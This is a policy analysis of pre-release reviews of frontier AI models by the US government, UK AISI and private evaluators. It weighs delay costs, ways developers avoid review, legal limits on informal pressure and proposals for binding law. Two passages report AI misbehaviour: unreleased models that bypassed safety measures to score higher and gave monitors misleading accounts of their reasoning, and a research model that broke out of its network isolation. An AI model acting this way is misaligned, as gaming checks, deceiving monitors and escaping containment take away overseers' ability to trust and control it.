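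Company finances give some idea of the scale, though the percentage doesn't translate directly into dollars. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public, is dated 26 October. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, the company took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026, $11.6 billion in the next three months and, by media accounts, $16.8 billion in the three after that. These totals cover the whole company, so they don't show what any one model earned.

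Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is about $1.3 billion a week. The $20 million a week in the invented example would be about 1.5% of that, which seems a plausible loss from launching one model late.

The estimate is much higher if new models caused all of the third quarter's growth. Had that growth started a week later, the quarter's revenue would have been about $400 million lower. The true cost of a week's delay is probably far lower, because sales of older models may have grown too.

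Anthropic's IPO filing also describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the company can already sell everything its computers produce, it loses fewer sales when a new model is late. It still loses something, because new models can be cheaper to run. Anthropic said Opus 5.5, launched in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

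Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of what happens when a company falls behind. Its revenue grew by 45%, compared with 147% in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. He also cites seasonal effects and customers' concerns about how Anthropic stores data. Even if the weaker models explain the whole slowdown, Anthropic still added $5.2 billion in revenue that quarter.

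Developers' own statements suggest that delay harms them but that they can tolerate it. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. If a company is willing to wait anyway, a review that runs at the same time adds little delay and so puts little pressure on it.

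How much a week's delay hurts a company also depends on when it happens. In September, three unnamed sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic was about to go public, so a delay then might also have worried investors.

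Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which gives researchers another way to estimate the cost of a delay. They could measure how far the share price moves when the company unexpectedly postpones a launch. They would have to exclude days when the whole market fell, and consider that investors may have been reacting to the danger that caused the delay rather than the delay itself.

Delay costs the reviewer much less money than it costs the developer. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about $190,000 a week, roughly a hundredth of the developer's loss in the invented example. But officials who hold up a popular product may face complaints from the company, its customers and politicians. UK AISI and private evaluators may also lose access to the next model.

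### Delaying one company or all of them

A delay that applies to every developer costs each of them less, because nobody loses ground to a rival.

Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 March and its main rival finishes a better one on 19 April. If neither has to wait, the first company leads for 49 days. If only the first company has to wait 30 days, it leads for 19. If both have to wait 30 days, the first company releases its model on 31 March and the rival on 19 May, so the lead is 49 days again. The first company then loses only what it would have earned by selling its new model a month earlier.

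A shared delay therefore does less damage, but it can put less pressure on developers to change their designs. Suppose that $15 million of the $20 million weekly loss comes from customers who switch to rivals, and $5 million comes from selling the new model later. In the earlier example, a safer design shortened the review by four weeks. Those four weeks are worth $80 million if the developer is the only one waiting, but only $20 million if its rivals will wait just as long as it does. A $50 million design change would no longer be worthwhile.

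The reviewer can avoid this loss of influence by applying the same rule to everyone while letting safe designs through faster. If safe designs take two weeks and risky ones take six, a developer with a risky design falls four weeks behind a rival with a safe one. Each of those four weeks costs the developer the full $20 million, so it still has a reason to pay for the safer design. The two weeks that everyone waits cost the developer $10 million instead of $40 million.

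The American reviews of 2026 treated developers differently. In June the government restricted one company's models after release and another's before release. The later framework reportedly covers only closed models from companies that choose to take part. Even the same wait might affect companies differently. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at the compliance firm TrustNet, said that large developers could handle a review more easily than small ones.

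Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, would not have to wait. But Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If every closed developer released its models 30 days later, the average gap would still be about three months. Further reviews would not shrink the gap more if developers kept training new models while they waited.

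On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but that other steps to slow AI development had to apply across the industry, as one would expect from a company that fears losing ground to rivals. Yet a month later it delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for other companies to act (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This case shows that a company can still delay a release on its own, although competition makes doing so harder.

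### Ways round the review

Developers can decline the American review because the June order makes it voluntary. Some executives expected customers to penalize developers that refused. Tyler Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that voluntary steps often become "a market expectation", especially for suppliers to government and critical infrastructure. A federal review could also help a company win contracts. These predictions date from June, before the framework existed. The ban on Anthropic's models later that month gave developers a stronger reason to cooperate.

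UK AISI is easier to skip, and Anthropic did so twice within a month, by Kelly's count.

#### Keeping a model inside the company

The June order covers models that a developer is about to share with outsiders, so a developer can avoid the review by using a model only for its own work. It can also gain a great deal from that work. Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's filing that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, while at least $5.9 billion, or about two-thirds, went on training, research and internal use. Much valuable work therefore happens before or without a release, although the estimate doesn't separate internal use from training.

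Internal use is especially attractive if AI can help build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without this approach. A developer could then delay a public launch for months and still get the benefit it cares about most.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly debating whether to keep their most capable models in-house or offer them only for certain purposes, such as science and mathematics. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an Axios story, attributes this to more than two dozen people familiar with the matter. Neither company had decided, and their reported reason for considering these limits was that they might not be able to make the models safe enough to release. The debate is therefore not evidence that they wanted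 to escape a review, but it does show that a powerful model can stay inside a company for some time.

Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe. Entrepreneur reports that the company plans to try a 14-day wait before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones, and that Amodei has proposed a law that would extend the wait to 60 to 90 days. For now, the company sets the length of the wait and can change it.

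#### Releasing many small updates

If a review begins only when a developer launches a new model, the developer could split one large improvement into several updates that each look too small to need one. Frequent updates are already normal in the industry. Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 within three months, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 before the June order. Competition and lower running costs are enough to explain such releases, so the releases don't show that anyone is avoiding a review.

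A model can improve a lot even when its name changes only slightly. Epoch AI measured a gap of about eight points on its index between the best open and closed models, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. One such update can therefore equal about four months of progress.

The June order partly guards against this tactic because it defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, whatever the developer calls them. An update that takes a model past the threshold for the first time should qualify. It is less clear whether a model that has already been reviewed must be reviewed again after an update.

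#### Staying below the threshold

A developer that wants to escape the review by weakening a model's hacking skills can't know exactly how much to weaken them, because the threshold is classified. It can get a rough idea by asking the government whether the model is likely to qualify.

The drawback is that programmers and hackers need many of the same skills. A model that cannot recognise a security hole is also worse at writing secure code, which customers pay for. Companies competing for first place have little reason to accept a worse model to save a few weeks, though a company whose model would only just exceed the threshold may be more tempted.

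#### Publishing the weights

The reported exemption for open models is unlikely to lead a company that makes its money by selling access to publish its models. It matters more because of companies that already publish theirs. If an open model is four months behind closed ones, it may soon offer abilities that a reviewer has just persuaded a closed developer to restrict. The restriction would still give defenders about four months to repair their systems. But that gap is an average for general ability and may be shorter or longer for hacking.

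#### Launching abroad first

An American developer would probably gain little by releasing a model overseas before the US government finished reviewing it. The Commerce Department's June ban applied to foreign users in particular, so an overseas release would involve the kind of access that officials had already restricted.

This tactic may work better against reviewers inside a company. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI, although its reasons are unclear. A developer can also exclude the reviewer's country from a release, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

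Keeping a model in-house limits the American review more than any other tactic. It is legal and cheap, and developers already use their models in-house before every launch. The other tactics either require a developer to weaken its product, give it away or risk a ban, or depend on how officials treat updates.

### What can a developer still change before launch?

A developer can change who gets a model almost immediately. OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 two days after Altman told staff about the government's request. Filters take somewhat longer to change. Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored Fable 5 within three weeks of the ban. Account monitoring should be similarly quick to adjust because it runs outside the model, though a company may have to hire people to follow up on the alerts.

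Securing the model itself takes more planning. When Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November to January, it planned to use the time to reassign technical staff and set up computing systems that better protect model weights, Scripps News reported. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model processes information, and a thief who copies them has the model. A reviewer who discovers weak security a few weeks before launch can ask the company to postpone the release, but a delay doesn't protect weights already on the company's computers.

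Habits that a model picks up in training are the hardest to change. According to unwire.hk, people familiar with the matter told Axios that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had learned to bypass safety measures to score higher. Some also left steps out of their written reasoning, or gave explanations that satisfied the monitors but did not reflect how they had reached an answer. Researchers had not found a reliable way to keep more capable models within their limits.

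A reviewer brought in late might detect such behaviour, but a filter that blocks dangerous requests would not stop it. The developer could train the model further, though that might not remove the behaviour. Otherwise, the developer could limit the model to tasks that people can check, or not release it.

Companies can change the conditions under which they train a model faster than they can change what it learns. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because an internal research model had broken through its network isolation. It now requires developers to train its frontier models in environments cut off from the internet. This makes an escape during training less likely, but doesn't change what a finished model has learned.

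Training decisions are largely settled by the last weeks before a launch, but a reviewer can still realistically influence who gets the model, when they get it, which requests the filters block and how closely the company monitors its users. The reviewer can also give the company a reason to postpone the release.

Reviewers who come in late can still influence how the developer trains its next model. Developers release models so often that an objection in June could affect a training plan by the autumn. But the developer has to know what the objection was and expect the reviewer to raise it again.

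### Do safer models get through faster?

The June order gives the government up to 30 days of early access, so officials could finish reviewing a safer model sooner. Cutting the review from 30 days to ten would save a developer 20 days, or about 41% of a typical lead, which would be a strong incentive to design models that are quick to review.

It is unclear whether the government works this way. Anthropic had good reason to think a new classifier would help end the ban on Fable 5, but the ban was a binding order issued in response to a known flaw. GPT-5.6 remained in preview for 13 days, and OpenAI has not said which of its "many changes", if any, shortened the wait. If officials needed that long to run their tests, no design change would have sped up the release.

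Developers also had trouble predicting what officials would want. In late July, it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the review was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The government completed the framework in August but kept it secret, so it did little to help companies that had not been briefed.

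Officials may not yet know exactly what they want either, and developers cannot prepare well for a test that reviewers have yet to design. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the US government has no standard process for testing how safely AI agents work in realistic settings. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, explained in the article that older tests checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed mistakes it made along the way.

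UK AISI is more predictable because it publishes technical reports, so developers can see what kinds of attack it tries. A private evaluator usually agrees the scope of its work with the developer in advance. But developers don't have to wait for either of them before a release, so they save no time by anticipating their objections.

### How secure is the reviewer?

The American review is strongest in its backstop power, which the Commerce Department has already used against one company.

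The same government has done little to protect its expert testers. Head Topics reported that the White House removed CAISI's new director in April, a replacement resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. A president can also abandon a voluntary framework without asking Congress. The White House offices that negotiated with OpenAI have more influence than CAISI, but they could lose interest in AI safety or use the review for other purposes. Developers would then have less reason to invest in safer designs and more reason to seek favor with officials.

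UK AISI has a larger budget and support from ministers, but it has no right of access and is not backed by anything equivalent to the June export controls. Private evaluators have the least protection. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule its independent oversight trust. Evaluators embedded there will need the founders' continued support.

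The US government partly meets both strictly necessary conditions, because a developer that fears a ban can't easily skip its review, and the length of the review may depend on the design. UK AISI and private evaluators meet neither, so any influence they have on models must come mainly from the information they provide. These ratings are judgments, and publication of the American framework could change several of them.

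| Condition | US government review | UK AISI | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to skip | Partly met: developers fear a ban, but can use models internally | Unmet: developers decide whether to share a model | Unmet: developers decide whether to hire them |
| Delay costs the developer more than the reviewer | Met, though the size of the loss is uncertain | Unmet: AISI cannot impose a delay and may lose access | Unmet: evaluators cannot impose a delay and may lose a client |
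| Length depends on the design | Partly met: a fix helped to end the Fable 5 ban, but the effect on GPT-5.6 is unclear | Unmet: releases do not have to wait | Unmet: releases do not have to wait |
| Comes in while change is cheap | Partly met: access and filters are still open | Partly met: access and filters are still open | Partly met: embedded evaluators could come in earlier |
| Predictable demands | Unmet for most developers: the framework is secret | Partly met: AISI publishes reports on its tests | Partly met: developers help to set the scope |
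| Backstop power | Met: the Commerce Department has used export controls | Unmet: AISI can warn ministers, who have no comparable power | Unmet in most cases: evaluators depend on someone else to act |
| Survives attempts to weaken it | Unmet: a president can drop the framework, and CAISI has lost two directors | Partly met: it has money and political support, but no right of access | Unmet: developers can end or narrow the work |

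## What rules would make such a review fair, and would a power to block work better?

Developers probably take part in the American review because they fear a ban. That fear gives reviewers influence, but it also lets officials pressure developers into doing things that no law allows officials to order. If Congress created a licence for AI models, companies would have two protections that they lack when officials privately ask them to delay a launch. The law would have to define who needed a licence, and a company could challenge a refusal in court.

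### When does a request become a threat?

American courts have dealt with informal pressure, mostly in cases about speech. In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications, as Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) recounts. When most members found a book or magazine "completely objectionable", the commission wrote to its distributors. It typically told them that the police had a list of the titles and that the state's attorney general would act if they did not comply.

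The commission could not order anything, and the attorney general did not have to act on its recommendations. The commission later softened its letters to say that cooperation would make it unnecessary to recommend prosecution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court still found the practice inconsistent with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A New York financial regulator had urged banks and insurers to reconsider doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The Court unanimously allowed the group's claim to proceed. It said officials may try to persuade a company, but may not threaten it with government action to make it punish or suppress someone else's speech. The Court was deciding only whether the group had a plausible case, so it assumed the group's account was true.

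The June request to OpenAI resembles the Rhode Island letters in that the White House offices had no power to stop GPT-5.6, but the Commerce Department had just taken a rival's models offline. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His statement makes another ban look more likely than the White House suggested in July, when an official said release decisions rest with the companies.

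A court might still see the AI cases differently, because the Rhode Island commission objected to what the books said, whereas officials in June worried about what a model could do to computer systems. Releasing a model also may not count as speech. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, courts have treated computer code as speech only when it resembles ordinary communication and its expressive value outweighs the job it does. GPT-5.6 can write essays, which is closer to ordinary communication, but it can also break into networks, where it is doing a job.

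Somebody also has to sue, and a developer that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next launch has a good reason not to. Its customers may feel freer to sue. SAN reported that a company was suing over the Commerce Department's order after losing access to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic has sued the government in a separate dispute. The company had said that its models could not safely be used for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government labelled it a "supply-chain risk". LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March. A federal judge ruled in its favour in late August, according to *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026).

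*Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* (Grossi, 2026) proposes tests that courts could use in such disputes. Before using a discretionary power in a way that burdens speech, officials would have to point to a law in which Congress clearly authorised that use. If a company shows that officials had leverage over it and seemed to be reacting to its opinions, the officials would also have to prove that they would have done the same for legitimate reasons.

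OpenAI would struggle to meet the second test, because nobody has suggested that officials delayed GPT-5.6 over the company's opinions. Anthropic could make a stronger case about the ban on Fable 5, since the government was already punishing the company for its public positions. But officials could reply that they acted on a report of a specific flaw.

The Cato Institute argued in October 2026 that nothing would stop a future government from abusing the same powers. Companies face more and more commitments, but no rule specifies which agency judges whether they have kept them, what counts as a failure, or how to appeal. A president could therefore call a chatbot dangerous when his real complaint was that it was "too woke".

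Cato also claims that a company cannot go to court if the government never publishes its reasons. Anthropic's victory suggests that this is too strong. But that ruling came five months after the preliminary injunction, and a new model typically leads its rivals for about seven weeks, so a developer could win its case long after the model had lost most of its value.

### Security review with published limits

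De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, criticizes the American framework but accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. Governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades. She asks whether officials will follow rules that outsiders can check or keep their discretion, in which case the outcome depends on relationships and often on politics.

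Export controls show that a review can be partly secret and still predictable. The American government has long published the encryption key lengths and levels of computer performance that trigger its controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could work out its obligations without learning how officials would test its product.

The same field also shows how badly such controls can fit a new technology. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online, but he would first have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions.

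In 1999, according to SAN, an appeals panel ruled against the remaining limits on publishing, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Regulators then loosened the rules again, and the case ended without a final ruling on appeal. Policy changes did more than the courts to settle the dispute, and it took years, which is longer than AI developers could wait.

De Mooy proposes judging any framework by five questions. Which models does it cover? How long can the review last, and what happens when the time runs out? Who gets early access? How can a developer contest a decision? What will the public learn, and when?

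### Secret criteria favour large firms

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September 2026 to publish its AI review framework. Officials had shown it to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Small companies therefore have to guess whether they will face a review that large companies can plan for.

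De Mooy proposes that the government publish what triggers a review. It could keep its test questions classified but describe the abilities that matter, the strength of evidence it needs, and how the NSA Director decides. Before a developer finishes training a model, it should be able to predict whether the model will qualify for review.

One simple trigger for review is the amount of computing power used in training, which developers know in advance. The draft Great American AI Act and an earlier California bill both used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods cut the computing power needed to a twentieth, a model that once took 10²⁶ calculations to train would take 5 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training that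 uses little computing power.

De Mooy would therefore use a published number only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Officials would then test those models for dangerous abilities, check for important changes after the original training, and consider how widely the developer plans to release them. This process is harder to evade, but its outcome is also harder to predict, so a small firm would lose some of the certainty that publishing the number was supposed to give it.

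Early access raises a similar problem. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations were on the government's approved list in August, with no published criteria for joining. Those organisations can strengthen their defences or build products before anyone else. Published criteria would let a small security firm or a university argue that it qualifies. Officials would still have to choose among applicants, because the delay protects nobody if every applicant gets the model.

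### A deadline that ends in release

A review with no firm end can become a ban that nobody has to justify. De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model by default. Officials who wanted to keep restricting it would have to name the law that allowed them to.

During the review, they could choose only from a fixed set of outcomes and would have to give written reasons for their choice. They could let the release proceed, attach conditions, limit who gets the model, delay the release for a set time to gather more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power.

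Congress tried another way to enforce deadlines in a law on federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which it passed on 1 December 2026. Under certain conditions, energy companies can sue an agency that misses a deadline by more than 60 days and has shown a pattern of treating some kinds of project worse than others, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* (2026). The law also generally stops judges from cancelling a project's approval because of a faulty environmental study. Instead, the agency gets up to 180 days to correct the study while the project continues, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026).

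Release by default would suit AI developers better than a right to sue, because sixty days is already longer than a typical model's lead and a lawsuit would add months.

Release by default is also risky because an understaffed office may run out of time on the model that most needs attention. If a fixed deadline makes safe and risky models wait equally long, it also removes most of developers' incentive to change a design.

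Some pressure to choose the safer design returns if officials can finish early. Suppose they clear a safe design in 14 days but use all 30 for a risky one. The safer design then saves 16 days, worth about $46 million at the hypothetical rate of $20 million a week. That is slightly less than the cost of a $50 million change.

Suppose officials can also extend the review of a risky design by 30 days if they give a reason. A developer certain of an extension can save 46 days by submitting the safer design. That is worth about $131 million, so even the $100 million change from the earlier example becomes worthwhile. If the developer thinks an extension is only 50% likely, the expected saving falls to 31 days, or about $89 million. It would then make the $50 million change but not the $100 million one.

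The requirement to give reasons would do much to make the review fair, because the developer would know what to fix. It would also make it harder to extend a review just because the testers are busy or officials dislike the company.

Officials who can extend a review once may want to do so again. White House staff held the silica rule for more than two and a half years despite a 90-day limit. Allowing only one extension, of fixed length, would prevent this, although officials might then ask for it routinely to be safe.

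### How can outsiders spot a rubber stamp?

Reviewers may also approve everything, or go easier on companies with friends in government. A weak review could be worse than none, because De Mooy expects the government could let companies advertise that their models had completed the review. Customers might take that as proof of safety.

She would give a developer a written explanation of each decision, including the evidence and the standard officials applied, with as little as possible removed for security reasons. The explanation would tell the developer how to get a restriction lifted, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided.

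De Mooy also considers what should happen if the reviewers fail to report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and keep a public list of any waivers and extensions. If they kept failing to report, the review would end unless Congress renewed it.

These measures would make favouritism easier to see. But only a few companies build covered models, so the yearly figures would cover few cases, and a lack of objections would not prove that the reviewers had been thorough. The figures would be more useful if they came with an explanation of what each developer changed during the review and why.

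Written reasons can turn into boilerplate, and an appeal is useful only if it is decided before the delay would end anyway. A developer may also choose not to appeal because the same officials will review its next model. A president who can create these protections by order can also remove them by order. Only Congress could prevent that, by putting the protections into law, and it could consider giving the reviewers a power to block in the same law.

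### Amodei's proposal for a binding law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for such a law. The law would cover companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to a Japanese account of the essay, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require or allow |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before release, and also when they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally; they disclose serious incidents |
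| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed private firms carry out the tests; officials can block a release, internal training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees |
| Waiting period | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation; an agency can extend the wait |
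| Standards that rise with ability | Officials can block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards are too weak for what it can do |

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. He opposes a complete halt to AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian country might then build the most powerful systems first.

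The waiting period would apply to work inside the company, which the June order does not cover. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no human involvement. Researchers would get time to study a new model before it helped design the next one. The fixed part of the wait would give developers little reason to change a design, but the possibility of an extension could give them one. The wait's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined a "much more capable" model, since a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

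According to Johnson, Amodei considered two ways to slow development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block new models until their safeguards were good enough. He preferred blocking models because it gives companies an incentive to make the technology safer. In terms of the cost formula, a developer can shorten the delay from a block by improving its safeguards, whereas a limit on computing power applies however careful the developer is.

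Amodei suggested that the Commerce Department's testing office, formerly called CAISI, could decide when a pause was justified. This would turn a small office with no permanent leader into one of the most powerful regulators in the industry. The office would need far more staff and some protection from the White House.

Anthropic has begun to apply a milder version of these rules to itself. Its planned 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier. During the wait, the company can still use such a model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe for internal use. The wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to require.

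Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, though some reports described the training delay itself as a delayed release. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

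Anthropic used some of the time to move staff to safety, security and monitoring. Dozens of technical employees had already switched, and more than 100 others were due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so the delay probably set the company back less than a complete stop would have. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress.

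### Too weak or too strong?

Several critics think Amodei's plan would not slow AI enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said the plan would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and a pause on advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

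Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what dangers a model will pose, so companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a strong objection to any review, binding or not, but it applies less to flaws that testers can demonstrate, such as a filter that users can bypass.

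Other critics doubt that Anthropic would support the law its chief executive describes. In October the company was privately promoting a draft bill that would have let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), citing a Politico report. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, a legal research institute, said it was the only federal bill the company had supported.

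Whether the $1 billion threshold is high depends on the evidence officials would need. A model that can break into well-defended company networks could plausibly cause that much damage. But if officials had to prove such an attack was imminent, they could rarely act in time. Bullock suggested writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly.

Critics on the other side fear the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI behave but not how to restrain the officials who could shut it down. He also expected leading companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had earlier raised a related point about Amodei's September essay, agreeing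 that commercial competition was dangerous but noting that Anthropic was winning the race whose pace it wanted to influence.

A law that covered only frontier developers would spare most newcomers at first. It could still protect the leading developers, because a challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it caught up. The remedies for a non-binding review apply here too, and they matter more when officials can block a model.

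Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* acknowledges that the public currently relies almost entirely on trust in the companies, but opposes mandatory standards for now because policymakers may not be able to design good ones. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but has a similar worry about enforcement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal little. He thinks Anthropic has already written one safety document for California's law and another that it actually uses.

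#### Would China catch up?

President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and help China. Amodei himself puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. If American companies lost 90 days waiting to release each new generation of models, and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would be gone after two to four generations.

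This is a worst case, because Amodei's wait would delay only one use of a new model. The company could still sell the model and continue other research. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants to slow China directly, by blocking its access to chips, chip-making equipment and foreign data centres, and by protecting American models from theft.

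Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese developers learn from American models and may steal them. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. That would shrink the loss but probably not eliminate it, since China has capable researchers of its own.

#### Could Congress pass such a law?

The November 2026 elections made a binding law more likely, but the president can veto it. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects Democrats to have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 250 of the 435 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

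Wiblin thinks Congress could more easily pass popular measures, such as whistleblower protections, or fund the testing office through a budget bill that the president would find hard to reject. A better-funded office would supply more information, but it would still have no right to delay a release.

### When the government deploys AI itself

Government agencies use AI as well as review it, so someone has to review the government too. Current federal rules mostly leave that review to the agencies themselves. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, an agency must test "high-impact" AI before using it, but the agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirement in writing. National security systems are exempt.

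A waiver is an easy way to avoid the review, like an AI company's decision to keep a model in-house. Publicity can make waivers less attractive, and De Mooy cites the budget office's practice on waivers as a precedent for her public list. But an agency that does not mind criticism can still use a waiver.

LawAI proposes giving Congress something close to a veto over the government's riskiest uses of AI. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. The government could not use most AI systems for these purposes unless Congress passed a law approving the specific system. Officials who deliberately broke the rule would face civil and criminal penalties.

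The argument for this is that AI might replace soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse illegal orders and who worry about prosecution and their reputations. A government could build an AI system that always obeys and does the work of a whole department. LawAI gives the example of software that combines data from many agencies, looks for possible crimes and obtains warrants. A malicious government could use it against political opponents and ignore its allies.

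Congress could judge a finished proposal for such a system, even though it could not write rules in advance for every choice in building it. The president would submit the test results, the safeguards, and a list of who could use the system and for what. Agencies could develop and test prototypes without approval, and narrow AI systems would be exempt. LawAI expects agencies to brief the relevant committees during development and ask which tests the committees want. That way, agencies would adapt to Congress's objections before the vote.

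| | Current federal rules | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the system | The agency that wants to use it | Congress, with its own technical staff |
| What happens without approval | The agency can issue itself a waiver | The agency cannot use the system |
| Main weakness | The reviewer works for the user | Congress may be too slow or divided to approve useful systems |

LawAI acknowledges that a polarised Congress might block useful technology, but argues that letting the executive branch supervise itself would be worse. Its proposal includes a new research office with separate staff for each party, so that members could get technical advice they trust. Even so, a divided Congress could delay a harmless system for years, and a Congress loyal to the president might take only a week to approve a dangerous system.

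### Advice, waits and vetoes compared

The table compares four kinds of review using the invented figures, assuming that a safe design clears the extendable review in 14 days, a risky one takes 60, and the model is worth $1 billion to its developer.

| Kind of review | Most a developer would pay to avoid delay or refusal | What it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Finds flaws quickly and cheaply |
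| Fixed wait of 30 days | Nothing | Gives testers time and the developer a certain date |
| Wait of up to 30 days, extendable by 30 more for stated reasons | $131 million | Rewards safer designs |
| Veto | $1 billion, if refusal is otherwise certain | Stops a model that no available safeguard makes safe |

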